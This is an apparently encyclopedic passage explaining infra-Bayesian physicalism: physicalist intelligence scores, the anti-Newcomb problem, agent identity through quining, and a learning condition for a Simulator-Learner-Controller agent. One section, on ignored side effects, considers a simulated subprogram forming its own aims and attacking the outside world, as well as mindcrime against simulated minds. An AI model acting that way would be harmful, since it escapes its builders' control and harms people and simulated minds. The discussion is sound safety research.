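The same qubit example shows that there can be more than one copy. With another measurement, the universe runs the agent's program on both 0 and 1 with a probability of at least one half, whatever the agent's policy. This resembles the many-worlds interpretation, except that not every branch has to contain a copy. A branch can also seem to disappear, because the upper probability that no continuation of a history has a copy can be higher than the upper probability that the history itself has none.

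The exact match fails, but the post proves a looser one. Let P be the Copenhagen probability that the agent's complete history belongs to some set. The upper probability that the universe runs none of the histories in the set lies between

1 − √(P(2 − P)) and 1 − P.

For P = 0.01 the limits are about 0.86 and 0.99, and for P = 0.99 they are about 0.00005 and 0.01. Histories that are very unlikely under the Born rule may therefore be almost certainly absent, and very likely ones are almost certainly present. The result for unlikely histories is weaker than it sounds, since the original transform also allows their copies to exist. For single histories, the exact match seems to return as the number of possible actions grows, but the post does not prove this.

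If seeing 0 has a loss of 0 and seeing 1 has a loss of 1, the Copenhagen loss in the qubit example is 0.5, while the physicalist loss is about 0.13 because only the copy with the lowest loss counts. If the agent keeps measuring a qubit that its actions cannot change, every later result repeats the first, and the gap between the two losses grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The gap per step disappears for the best policies if the agent can always recover from a bad result. The theorem assumes that each observation determines the environment's state, that some policy can lead from any state to any other with positive probability, and that the loss adds up over the steps. Under these conditions, the lowest possible physicalist and Copenhagen losses differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps, and a policy that is best by one standard is nearly best by the other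 in the long run. The gap per step can persist for other policies, because a bad one may remain stuck with its first result.

These theorems support the theory's treatment of quantum mechanics more than its treatment of agents without a boundary. The model divides the universe into agent and environment from the start, and the policy's effect on the physics is an assumption. In a more realistic model, that effect would have to follow from an account of how the agent arose within the universe, which nobody has yet formalized.

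The proofs also rely on the original bridge transform. For the upper limit, 1 − P, the post considers only the agent's memory tape, which reduces the problem to the causal case of Corollary 4.3. It then uses the fact that adding other measurements to the physical state never introduces new possibilities. The model's definition depends on the same fact, since it adds more and more measurements and keeps only the possibilities that remain after every addition. The conservative transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lacks this property, so the model needs at least a new definition before the theorems can apply to the revised theory. Kosoy regards the quantum result as a milestone but has said it still needs to be checked for the revised theory.

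## Scoring programs, and which program an agent takes itself to be

The policy loss ranks policies for an agent whose code stays fixed. This is not enough to judge the agent, because its code already determines its policy. Suppose the best policy in the two rooms is to raise the left arm in both, but the program G raises the right arm in both. The low loss of the best policy then doesn't show that G performs well. Kosoy and Appel therefore also define a score for the program itself.

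### Physicalist intelligence

The score compares what G does with what a random policy would do in its place. Let G∗ be the policy that G implements, and draw a policy π from some baseline distribution ξ. The physicalist intelligence of G is

g(G) = −log₂ Pr[L_pol(π) ≤ L_pol(G∗)],

or minus the logarithm of the chance that the random policy does at least as well as G. If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. Halving the chance adds one bit.

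Suppose again that a random event puts the agent in the red room with probability 0.6 and in the green room with probability 0.4. In the red room, the left arm has a loss of 0.2 and the right arm has a loss of 0.7. In the green room, the left arm has a loss of 0.4 and the right arm has a loss of 0.9. If ξ gives the four policies equal probability, the scores are as follows.

| Policy of G (red, green) | Expected loss | Policies that do at least as well | Score in bits |
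|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.28 | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| Left, right | 0.48 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0.58 | 3 of 4 | 0.42 |
| Right, right | 0.78 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Only the order of the losses matters, so doubling them all doesn't change the score. A program also doesn't score higher for running in a favorable universe, because the random policy it is compared with runs in the same universe. The evidential measure that Kosoy considered in 2014 lacked this property.

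Ties for the lowest loss limit how high a program can score. For the agent that acts three times, the fair counterfactual does not depend on what a policy does on 14 of the 21 histories, so at least 2¹⁴ of the 2²¹ policies share the lowest loss. If all policies are equally probable, no program can score more than 7 bits.

Kosoy and Appel instead suggest using a simplicity prior for the baseline as well as for the hypotheses. Under this baseline, a policy that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at least roughly one in a million. Drawing that policy at random counts as doing at least as well, so a program that implements it can score at most about 20 bits. A high score therefore requires a policy that is both good and hard to describe.

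### Two programs with the same policy

Two programs that implement the same policy can have different scores, because L_pol depends on the agent's code in two ways. The code determines which entries the agent imagines changing in the list of computations, and it can also appear in the loss function.

Suppose G and G′ both raise the left arm in both rooms, and both have a loss of 0 if Alice hears a song and 1 if she does not. The song plays only if G outputs "left" on the red room, and no hypothesis links the outputs of G and G′. For G, the two policies that raise the left arm in the red room have a loss of 0 and the other two have a loss of 1, so G scores 1 bit. For G′, all four policies have the same loss, so G′ scores 0 bits.

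A selfish loss depends on the experiences of the program being scored, so it depends directly on the code. If the universe never runs a selfish program, the program's loss is 0.9 whatever its policy, and its score is zero however sophisticated its code. But a small chance of being run is enough to restore the score. If a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 puts the program in the two rooms, the policies rank in the same order as in the table, and a program that raises its left arm in both rooms again scores 2 bits.

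### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the intelligence measure on which AIXI scores highest. Kosoy's overview of her research, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists two limitations of that measure. The measure depends on the programming language used to define simplicity, and no useful theorem limits this dependence. It also assumes that the agent's goal is a reward that arrives with its observations.

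The physicalist counterpart of AIXI would be an agent with an infinite score, meaning that a random policy has no chance of doing as well. Kosoy and Appel saw no obvious way to define such an agent. Their definition of the score covers only programs that a computer can run, which excludes AIXI.

One could extend the definition to agents with ready-made answers that no single program has to calculate. But the best policy for an agent depends on its code, and building that policy into the agent changes the code, which may change which policy is best. A perfect agent would have to be a fixed point, an agent whose own policy is the best one for its own code:

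L_pol(G, G∗) = min over π of L_pol(G, π).

Here the first argument is the code and the second is the policy. It is unclear whether this equation has a solution for such agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that it seems impossible to define an ideal agent in this framework, or at least that an ideal agent is a less natural object there than a measure of agency.

A computable program G can avoid the circularity by accepting a policy that may be slightly worse than the best one. It uses quining to obtain its own text, searches through policies until it finds one whose loss is within a small ε of the lowest possible loss for that text, and follows that policy from then on. G does not need to predict itself during the search, because L_pol depends on G's text but not on what G actually outputs.

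Such a search is far beyond any real computer. Even the agent that acts ten times has 349,525 possible histories, and so 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ policies. The construction is meant to show that good agents exist in principle. Kosoy and Appel expected that working out the theory for an infinite time horizon would make it possible to prove that programs with arbitrarily high finite scores exist.

They did not prove this, and a small ε is not enough by itself, because the score is high only if few policies in the baseline come within ε of the lowest loss. If one draw in eight were tied for best, the score could never exceed 3 bits, however small ε was. Changing ε also changes the program's text, so the ranking of policies may change too.

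### The anti-Newcomb problem

The search relies on the agent identifying itself by its exact source code. Kosoy had already criticized this idea in *Identity and quining in UDT*. The post describes an "anti-Newcomb problem", in which Omega fills the boxes as in Newcomb's problem but simulates what an agent that follows updateless decision theory would do in the player's place, rather than simulating the player.

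For an updateless player, this looks the same as the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Omega is running the player's own code, so the player takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated updateless agent takes only one box and Omega has therefore filled the large one. An updateless agent that expected this problem would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself.

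According to Kosoy, the updateless agent uses too little information to decide what counts as itself. An AI's builders know where it is, for instance inside a particular robot. The AI seems to have no reason to consider that it might be something else merely because that thing has the same code.

Some agent will do badly whichever theory Omega simulates, so Kosoy also considered the version in which Omega simulates XDT, a placeholder name for the correct decision theory. If XDT takes both boxes, Omega leaves the large one empty, so a player that takes both gets $1,000 and a player that takes only the large one gets nothing. XDT gets only $1,000, but no other program would have done better, so a programmer who knows this has no reason to build a different one.

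One reader objected that an XDT agent facing this problem could take one box and get $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. The reader was asking which choice by XDT leads to the most money, given that the choice also determines what Omega does. Kosoy was instead asking which program a rational builder would install, given that Omega's simulation runs XDT whatever the builder does.

### Identifying an agent by its origin

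Kosoy's remedies use the builder's point of view. A program called the precursor writes another, the successor, which makes the decision. The successor evaluates what would happen if the precursor had written something different, rather than what would happen if its own code had a different policy. The precursor did not write Omega's simulation, so the successor should not treat the simulation as itself.

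The simplest version supposes only that the precursor wrote some program with a given policy. This version can fail if Omega's simulated agent reasons by the same rule, because the successor may suspect that the precursor's program does too. Supposing that the precursor's program takes one box then makes it more likely that the simulated agent does, so the successor may take one box after all.

Kosoy fixes this by supposing that the precursor wrote a lookup table, a list of inputs with a fixed output for each. A lookup table does not reason, so its output gives no information about what a reasoning agent would do. But the table would be astronomically large for any realistic set of inputs, so the post offers several alternatives.

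| What the successor supposes the precursor wrote | Needs quining? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any program with a given policy | no | can still treat Omega's simulation as linked to its choice |
| A lookup table for the policy | no | the table is too large |
| A particular program, found within a time limit | no | the search ignores the input actually received |
| A program with a fixed response to the input actually received | no | ignores what happens on other inputs |
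| The successor's own code, with a fixed response to that input added | yes | the successor must know its own code |

Ignoring other inputs is a serious drawback because it makes the agent fail in cases like counterfactual mugging. The last version deals with this by letting copies that receive different inputs take each other into account.

Wei Dai raised a problem with all versions that imagine a different precursor. A successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and find out what it actually wrote. It would then have to reason from a supposition it knew to be false, which is the same difficulty as with the $5 and $10 bills. Kosoy suggested that the successor could estimate the consequences using only as much computing power as the precursor had, and use the rest to search through more options. She said the idea needed more thought.

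Another reader objected that agents use quining to recognize and cooperate with copies of themselves, and that agents identified by their origin would not do this. Kosoy replied that two agents with matching precursors would still cooperate, because an assumption about what one precursor wrote also determines what the other wrote. The version with a time limit can also cooperate with an ordinary updateless agent, since its search may select an updateless program to run.

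### Can a theory be blamed for losing?

Several readers doubted that the anti-Newcomb problem revealed a fault, because for any algorithm, one can imagine a world that punishes it. One reader described a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a particular algorithm. The algorithm's poor performance there is not evidence of how well it makes decisions.

Kosoy answered that the proton beam responds to the algorithm itself, whereas in the anti-Newcomb problem the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes. No theory can be best in every world, but one might be best in every problem where the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions.

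This class also contains traps. Suppose the player chooses one of ten numbers, and Omega punishes the player for choosing the same number as a simulated XDT agent. If XDT always chooses 7, it always loses, and any player that chooses another number wins. Kosoy solves this by letting XDT choose at random. If it chooses each number with equal probability, and the player's choice is independent of the simulation's, every player has a one-in-ten chance of a match.

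A critic replied that Omega could predict the probabilities and punish those instead. In the hardest case, Omega runs many copies of the player and many copies of XDT, and punishes the player if the two sets of results are similar. Kosoy proposed giving all copies of the player the same secret random bits, like a password that the builder chooses before Omega makes the copies. The critic thought this defeated the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy answered that the theory would still cover far more problems than causal decision theory does, including Newcomb's problem. Even so, the class of problems on which a theory could be best depends on what Omega is allowed to know.

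### More than one quine

Infra-Bayesian physicalism identifies an agent by its source code, without a precursor. Kosoy later pointed out that this doesn't determine a single program. Many programs can obtain their own text by quining and then apply the theory to it. Each is a separate fixed point, and their decisions may differ, so the theory can give several answers about what to do.

The anti-Newcomb problem shows how. Suppose Omega simulates G, and the player runs G′, which follows the same theory but has a slightly different text. The player's hypotheses leave the output of G open and do not link it to the output of G′. If the loss is the shortfall from $1,001,000, the player compares these figures:

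| What G does in Omega's simulation | Loss if G′ takes one box | Loss if G′ takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000 | 0 |
| Takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Worst case | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

G′ takes both boxes. G takes one box when it is the player, so Omega fills the large box, and G′ gets $1,001,000, as much as the causal player. G′ would take one box too if its hypotheses implied that the two programs always give the same output.

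Physicalist intelligence gives both programs the same score. When there are two equally probable policies, G and G′ each score 1 bit, G for taking one box and G′ for taking both, because each does what is best for its own code. The score can show that a program uses its position badly, but not that its builder should have chosen a different program.

Kosoy suggested that having several quines might also resolve a puzzle about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones. Randomly paired agents play the game once, each without knowing which kind the other is.

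In a version with three agents, two are updateless and one is causal. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the updateless agents cooperate, each is equally likely to meet the other or the causal agent, so each averages 1.5. If they defect, everyone gets 1, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects, always meets a cooperator, and gets 5. If it became updateless and cooperated too, all three would get 3. Dai worries that a causal agent therefore has no reason to adopt a theory that is supposed to be an improvement.

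The outcome depends on which quines the agents run. If two agents run G and the third runs an unlinked version, G′, the third defects and gets 5, as the causal agent does. The causal agent could therefore switch to the updateless theory at no loss if it switched to the right program. But if all three run versions that do not recognize one another, all of them defect and get 1. The theory allows each of these programs and doesn't determine which one to build, so the builders face the same puzzle when they choose a program.

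In the discussion of Dai's post, Kosoy had outlined another approach, which she called infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand. When a group of agents can guarantee what its members demand, they settle on a joint strategy, and the others continue. Three identical agents all cooperate. If two lower their demands at the same pace and the third is much slower, the two cooperate and the third defects. If all three move at very different paces, they may all defect. Kosoy first said that the outcome would always be efficient, but withdrew this claim while working out the answer.

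She argued that every theory must have more than one answer. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver following any sensible theory swerves for a rock, which never swerves. But if the theory gives a unique outcome when both drivers follow it, that outcome has to be symmetric, for example a coin toss to decide who swerves. The rock therefore does better against a driver following the theory than another driver following the same theory does.

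Dai did not think this settled the matter, because a rock is not a decision theory that an agent might consider adopting. Dai also said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior, which affects how an agent haggles, turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy accepts that the prior is subjective, and compares choosing it to choosing a programming language for measuring simplicity. Haggling was an unpublished research direction at the time, and she had not yet found natural conditions under which a learning agent would haggle.

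### Agents that do not know their own code

Dai also lists as an open problem that updateless decision theory assumes an agent has access to its source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Humans have neither, so it is unclear how they should work out which other decisions are linked to their own. The remedies in *Identity and quining in UDT* that avoid quining were partly meant for agents without this access.

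In reply to Dai, Kosoy suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their code, in the form of an intuitive sense of what kind of mind counts as "you". Kosoy also suggested that a version of the theory might allow an agent to be uncertain about its own code, or that humans might be cartesian agents, in which case they would not need access to their code.

She later decided that the objection is not really a problem, for reasons that depend on how one uses the theory. When used as advice, the theory recommends following a procedure that can obtain its own text by quining, so a person who follows it does not need the source code of a human brain. In effect, the person runs a physicalist agent inside their own mind, with their own prior and values.

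This answer still relies on the person's hypotheses. Suppose a predictor has scanned someone's brain, and the person then works through the procedure on paper. The prediction depends on the brain, which is separate from the procedure's text. Supposing a different output for the procedure therefore changes the expected prediction only if the person's hypotheses link the output to the prediction. A strong link is plausible only if the person reliably does what the procedure recommends.

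The theory requires even less of an agent when it is used descriptively. An observer has to know the agent's code to calculate its physicalist intelligence, but the agent doesn't have to know it. The definition also requires a loss function and a prior, which nobody can observe directly in a human. Kosoy thinks the definition could be extended to infer both, along the lines of a measure she calls the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM).

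ADAM searches for the goal and prior that best explain a policy. It scores each explanation by how well the policy pursues the goal, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and prior. Without this penalty, any behaviour would look perfectly rational, because the agent's goal could always be to do exactly what it did. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, such a goal also takes about 100 bits, which cancels the gain.

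The version of ADAM in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is for cartesian agents. Kosoy hopes to combine it with the bridge transform to make an "agent detector", which would take a hypothesis about the universe, find the programs the universe runs, and pick out those that are agents. She does not know what the detector would find in a human, including where it would draw the boundary between the person and their inputs. She speculates that it might treat part of a person's mental life as communication with an internal computer.

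## Learning when the learner is part of the model

A policy that is optimal under an agent's prior can still do badly in the agent's actual universe. Learning theorists measure this shortfall as regret, the agent's loss minus the lowest loss any policy could have had in the same environment. Suppose one lever has an average loss of 0.3 per pull and another has 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it pulls each lever 50 times and then keeps to the one that did better, the 50 pulls on the worse lever each add 0.4 to its expected loss. Its expected regret over 10,000 pulls is about 20, or 0.002 per pull.

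A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in some class. The class is learnable if some family of policies can bring the average regret towards zero in every environment in it. For an infra-Bayesian agent, each hypothesis is a set of environments, and regret is measured against the best worst-case loss for that set. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the guarantee holds as long as the true environment is in the set.

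Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs such a regret bound to justify its rules. In the prankster example, the fair counterfactual makes the agent give up 0.2, by its own prior, so that it can rely on its memory. Without a bound, nobody knows what the agent gains in return. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that regret bounds are essential for proving an agent safe, and that they might also rigorously define what makes an algorithm an agent.

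Kosoy and Appel published the theory in 2021 without proving a regret bound for physicalist agents. A year later, Kosoy wrote that she had mostly worked on bandits, problems of repeated choice like the one with the levers, and had made little progress on physicalism's open questions. In April 2025, after the conservative bridge transform removed the restriction on losses, Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory "the biggest hole in the theory".

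### Cheap experiments and traps

Kosoy hoped in 2022 for a bound that covers an agent able to run an experiment that reveals the true hypothesis and adds almost nothing to the loss. Such a bound is plausible because the policy loss is a weighted sum over hypotheses. Suppose that running the experiment and acting on the result gives a loss at most c above the best possible under every hypothesis. The policy that the agent chooses has a weighted sum at least as low, so its regret under a hypothesis with prior weight ζ is at most c/ζ. If c is 0.001 and ζ is 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1.

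It is hard to show that the experimental policy comes within c of the best under every physicalist hypothesis. The universe may run the agent's program on several results of the experiment at once, and the loss can depend on all of them. The record of the experiment may also fail the memory condition of the fair counterfactual, in which case the policy doesn't apply to what the agent does next.

Many experiments risk a large loss. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven, where the loss is minimal forever, and any other move leads to Hell, where it is maximal forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that chooses the first environment's good move with probability p has an average regret of 1 − p in that environment and p in the other, so in one of them its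 regret is at least ½, however long it runs. The post concludes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to act when there may be such traps.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy later proposed a definition of learning that gives up on guarantees about physics. The proposal mentions a conflict between updatelessness and learning that Demski described in August 2024, so she posted it after that. She posted it before December 2025, when she cited its regret criterion in a reply to him. It probably dates from after April 2025, because Ogren listed the definition of physicalist regret as future work that month.

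The agent learns only about computable mathematics, that is, what programs output. Running an unhelpful program wastes some time but rules out no later options, if we ignore the program's side effects. This kind of learning is also enough for planning, because which plan is best under a given prior about physics is a mathematical question. An agent that learns enough mathematics will therefore approach the best plan under that prior. If an experiment is worth running, the plan will include it.

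Kosoy divides the agent into three parts.

| Part | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | runs the programs that the Learner orders and returns the results | training |
| Learner | decides which programs to run and writes a program for the Controller | training |
| Controller | runs the finished program, receives observations and acts on the world | deployment |

Training lasts τ steps, during which the agent receives no outside observations. Suppose a robot must later bet on whether a program P outputs 0 or 1, and P takes 1,000 steps to run. With enough training time, the Learner has the Simulator run P, gets the output 1, and writes "bet on 1" for the Controller. If training is too short to run P, the Learner has to guess.

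The agent's beliefs also come in separate parts. A hypothesis Θ covers the outputs of programs, and the Learner has a whole class of these to learn from. A single fixed prior, ξ, covers physics. For each list of outputs y, it gives a belief about the manifest facts α, the set of lists that the physical world does not rule out. Kosoy requires the two parts to fit together as follows:

- The physical world never rules out the correct list.
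- If ξ allows a belief about α when y is correct, then it also allows, when another list y′ is correct, whatever remains of that belief after deleting the cases that rule out y′.
- Replacing the correct list with others that the physical world leaves open never produces a belief about mathematics that Θ excludes.

These conditions ensure that Θ and ξ together form a valid hypothesis of the revised theory. They also assume that every hypothesis splits neatly into mathematics and physics, and Kosoy left open whether to relax this assumption.

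As an example of ξ, she suggests a prior built from programs that can look up entries in two lists, the correct one and a rival. Each program decides whether the physical world rules out the rival, and it can decide that the world does so only if it has looked up an entry where the lists differ. A universe described by such a program can therefore reveal another program's output only if the universe's laws use that output.

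### Varying only the Learner

To compare policies, the agent supposes that the Learner behaves differently while the Simulator and the Controller stay as they are. A metapolicy μ assigns the Learner a policy for every training time. To test a policy π at training time τ, the agent supposes that the Learner follows μ at all shorter training times and π at τ. Call this combination ν. A list y is consistent with ν if it meets two conditions:

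1. For every training time shorter than τ, y gives the Learner's program exactly the choices that ν prescribes.
2. For every training time up to and including τ, y has the whole machine respond to each outside history as it would with ν in the Learner's place.

In symbols, with D_S, D_L and D_C for the source code of the three parts and ⊗ for running them together, the conditions are

D_L(y, k, h) = ν(k, h) for all k < τ,

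(D_S ⊗ D_L ⊗ D_C)(y, k, h) = (D_S ⊗ ν ⊗ D_C)(y, k, h) for all k ≤ τ.

In the first line, h is a record of the Learner's interactions with the Simulator, and in the second it is a history of actions and observations in the outside world.

At τ itself, only the machine's outward behaviour has to match. If one Learner runs P before writing "bet on 1" and another writes it immediately, the two count as the same in every list where P outputs 1. The supposition also doesn't cover a copy of the Learner that a prankster has connected to a false Simulator. This lets the Learner trust the Simulator's results, much as the fair counterfactual lets the agent trust its memory and its computer. The Controller has to be trustworthy too, because otherwise the agent's actions and observations would no longer be connected to the outside world.

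The first condition lets the Learner treat the choices of its less-trained versions as known facts, but it could not treat its own current choice this way. Kosoy pointed out in an interview with AXRP (2021) that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own action, since the agent might hear the prediction and do the opposite.

### Random sampling

The Learner must be able to choose at random. Suppose it is estimating how often a plan fails and can simulate only 100 cases out of a million. If it always picks the same 100, the worst-case rule covers lists in which the plan works in exactly those cases and fails in all the others. If it picks at random and the plan fails in a tenth of all cases, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

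Random sampling helps only if the agent can disregard such small probabilities, and a physicalist agent cannot always do so. If the universe contains enough copies of the agent, some of them will draw a misleading sample. A predictor might also respond to the exact probabilities in the Learner's program. Kosoy therefore gives the agent a more forgiving loss. Let V_τ(π) be the worst-case expected loss under Θ and ξ when the Learner follows π at training time τ, with the loss counted as zero on inconsistent lists. The forgiving loss of μ is

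F_τ(μ) = min over π of [V_τ(π) + d(π, μ_τ)],

where μ_τ is the policy that μ assigns to τ. The distance d is the total variation distance between the two policies' behaviour, taken for whichever responses by the Simulator make it largest.

For example, suppose Omega imposes a loss of 1 on any agent with a nonzero chance of betting wrongly, and a loss of 0 on any other agent. An agent that bets wrongly with probability 0.001 then has a real loss of 1. But its forgiving loss is only 0.001, because a policy at distance 0.001 never bets wrongly and has a loss of 0. Kosoy suspects that this problem disappears when small changes in the agent's probabilities cause only proportionately small changes in Omega's response. After enough repetitions, the agent's behaviour should then approach what functional decision theory recommends.

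### The regret inequality

The learning condition compares the forgiving loss with the loss of the best policy at each training time. Added up over all training times below N, the difference must be no more than a small allowance:

Σ F_τ(μ) ≤ Σ [min over π of V_τ(π) + p_τ × ε(Θ, N)].

Both sums run over τ from 0 to N − 1. The allowance ε(Θ, N) must shrink to zero as N grows. The term p_τ is the highest probability the beliefs allow that a copy of the agent exists and has followed μ up to τ. If the agent has at most a 1% chance of existing, the allowance is a hundred times smaller, so regret has to be low even given that the agent exists.

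In the example of the robot that bets on P, Θ is the hypothesis that P outputs 1. The best policy has a loss of 0 at every training time. The Learner may guess wrongly and lose 1 at each training time below 1,000 steps, but from 1,000 steps on it runs P and loses nothing. If the robot certainly exists, the inequality holds with ε = 1,000/N, which is 0.01 when N is 100,000.

Each training time τ stands for a separate agent that trains for τ steps and then acts. A mistake at one training time therefore can't ruin the next, which is how the condition avoids traps in the learning process. Traps in the physical world remain, and how well the agent avoids them depends on its prior ξ. Faced with Heaven and Hell, it would make the move that is best under ξ, and if ξ is a bad prior, it would end up in Hell without violating the inequality.

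The allowance depends on Θ because some hypotheses take longer to test. Kosoy expects it to reflect the length of the hypothesis and the computing time the most informative tests require. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt, since no amount of running them would settle a claim about their output. She proposed the condition as a definition, without proving that any Learner satisfies it.

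### Ignored side effects

Running a program on the Simulator has effects besides its result, such as using electricity and producing heat. It can also change the loss directly, because under this theory a simulated experience is as real as any other. If the Learner tests a plan by simulating Alice in pain in full detail, the universe runs that experience. People in the field call such harm to simulated minds "mindcrime".

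The learning condition ignores all of these effects at the current training time. Kosoy ignores them because learning requires unlimited experimentation, which is usually impossible if every experiment might do harm. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests a similar exception, in which the agent tolerates mindcrime on a single trusted computer. Without this exception, a physicalist agent that cares about Alice would avoid simulating her suffering and rely on rougher estimates.

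Kosoy also considered whether the ignored effects could be dangerous, for instance if a program inside the Simulator developed its own aims and attacked the outside world. She thinks this unlikely during training, because nothing inside the machine receives outside observations that could teach it how to attack. During deployment, any danger would come from the program that the Controller runs, and the learning condition takes that program's effects into account. The agent might also use its actions to make itself safer, though this would probably require a carefully designed prior. These arguments don't address mindcrime, which needs no contact with the outside world. They are also not conclusive about attacks, because the Learner trains with a detailed prior about physics and may be able to work out a lot about its surroundings.

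### Fairness as a defence

An agent that fully followed its prior would count every consequence it expected, including the side effects of its own calculations and the reactions of others to its exact probabilities. Kosoy accepts that critics could say her proposal departs from updatelessness in both respects. Her defence draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the objection that Omega could reward irrational agents. Yudkowsky answered that a decision problem is fair only if its outcome depends on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Kosoy argues that one should likewise not judge an agent by its internal thought process or by the exact probabilities behind its decisions.

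Demski relied on the same idea in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He said that for updateless agents to have no reason to change themselves, the environment must ignore their "rituals of cognition", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky used the principle to decide which problems fairly test a theory, whereas Kosoy's proposal builds it into the agent, which then disregards some consequences even when it expects them. Disregarding consequences seems easier to accept for exact probabilities than for side effects. A predictor that punishes a 0.001 chance of error is an artificial obstacle, but if the Learner simulates Alice in pain, the agent's own conduct causes the harm.

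### A repeated logical coin

The proposal gives a definite answer to one of Demski's puzzles. Omega repeats the counterlogical mugging at every training time, always with the same digit of π, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Suppose it is odd. Under the true hypothesis, paying costs $100 more than refusing each time. If the agent always pays, its average regret stays at $100 however large N becomes, which violates the learning condition. So the agent must eventually refuse almost every time.

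If Omega uses a new digit each time, Kosoy expects the agent to keep paying. A new digit presumably has to be one the Learner can't work out in the time available. Otherwise the Learner could test a hypothesis about all the digits and would stop paying whenever one was odd. Kosoy did not define "new" exactly, but noted that Omega could also change the digit only once every fixed number of rounds. She thinks this arguably resolves the conflict between updatelessness and learning, though she has not worked out exactly when the two agree.

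Readers of Demski's post had reached similar views informally. One suggested that the agent should stop paying on the day it would have learned the digit anyway. Another would always pay for a coin toss but leaned towards never paying for a digit of π, because a universe with a different digit would probably conflict with other observations.

### What repetition adds

Kosoy presented a related result at a 2025 conference on agent foundations. It concerns the rule that restricts beliefs to cases consistent with a policy and takes the worst remaining loss. She called the general form of this rule, which makes no reference to source code or physics, Disambiguative Decision Theory. She compared its recommendations with those of functional decision theory, but granted that nobody has rigorously defined that theory's logical counterfactuals.

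In one of her examples, Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows functional decision theory always presses A, or always presses B.

The loss is the shortfall from $4. If the agent supposes that it always presses A, the worst case is a program that presses A after heads and B after tails. After heads, the program's behaviour fits the supposition, and the loss is $4. After tails, it doesn't, so the rule deletes that half of the weight. This leaves a worst-case loss of $2, compared with $1 for always pressing C, so in a single round the agent presses C.

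Repeating the game does not make the worst case against A any worse. A program that presses different buttons in two rounds loses 8 in total but keeps only a quarter of its weight.

| Rounds | Worst-case total loss, always A | Worst-case total loss, always C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |

Kosoy's theorem states that the two theories agree on every stable problem, given enough repetitions. A problem is stable if, for at least one best policy, any other policy that is certain to look the same in practice is also best. The theorem does not cover the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but it applies if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake.

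Oddly, adding a constant to every loss can change the rule's recommendation. If we add 3 to every loss in the button game, the worst-case loss in a single round is 3.5 for A and 4 for C, so the agent presses A. Kosoy also studied the limit as the constant goes to infinity. In that limit, the rule matches functional decision theory on stable problems even without repetition, but she thinks it is incompatible with learning because a tiny change in a probability can reverse its choice.

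### Outside criticism and rival models

Few outsiders have examined the theory in detail, partly because it is hard to read. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* describes a $1,480 prize for explaining infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. No entry did exactly that, but the organizer awarded 75% of the money to David Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction, describing it as the only entry that departed significantly from the original presentation.

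In the discussion of Demski's post, one of the critics who thought that no general rule can identify the safe updates concluded that researchers should study the particular priors and dangers that people face instead of looking for a general formalism. Demski replied that theories with unrealistic assumptions often survive in outline when the assumptions improve, as Newtonian gravity did after general relativity. Kosoy's proposal partly fits the critic's view, since it gives no guarantees about physical traps and leaves them to the prior.

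*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* objects to this reliance on the prior and argues that people should build agents that keep updating at least until the agents know more than their builders. Kosoy's agent would learn mathematics that its builders do not know, but it would still judge every plan by a prior about physics that they had fixed beforehand. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes builders who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and discard the other. Kosoy's definition allows this only if the builders can turn the question into one about the outputs of programs.

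*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* also mentions an unfinished rival theory in which agents have no uncertainty about computation, and so would already know everything that Kosoy's Learner has to find out. Kosoy's Learner avoids the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found in the self-predicting version of AIXI, because its hypotheses leave its current choice open. But no theorem about physicalist agents matches Wyeth and Hutter's positive result for the rescaled rule.
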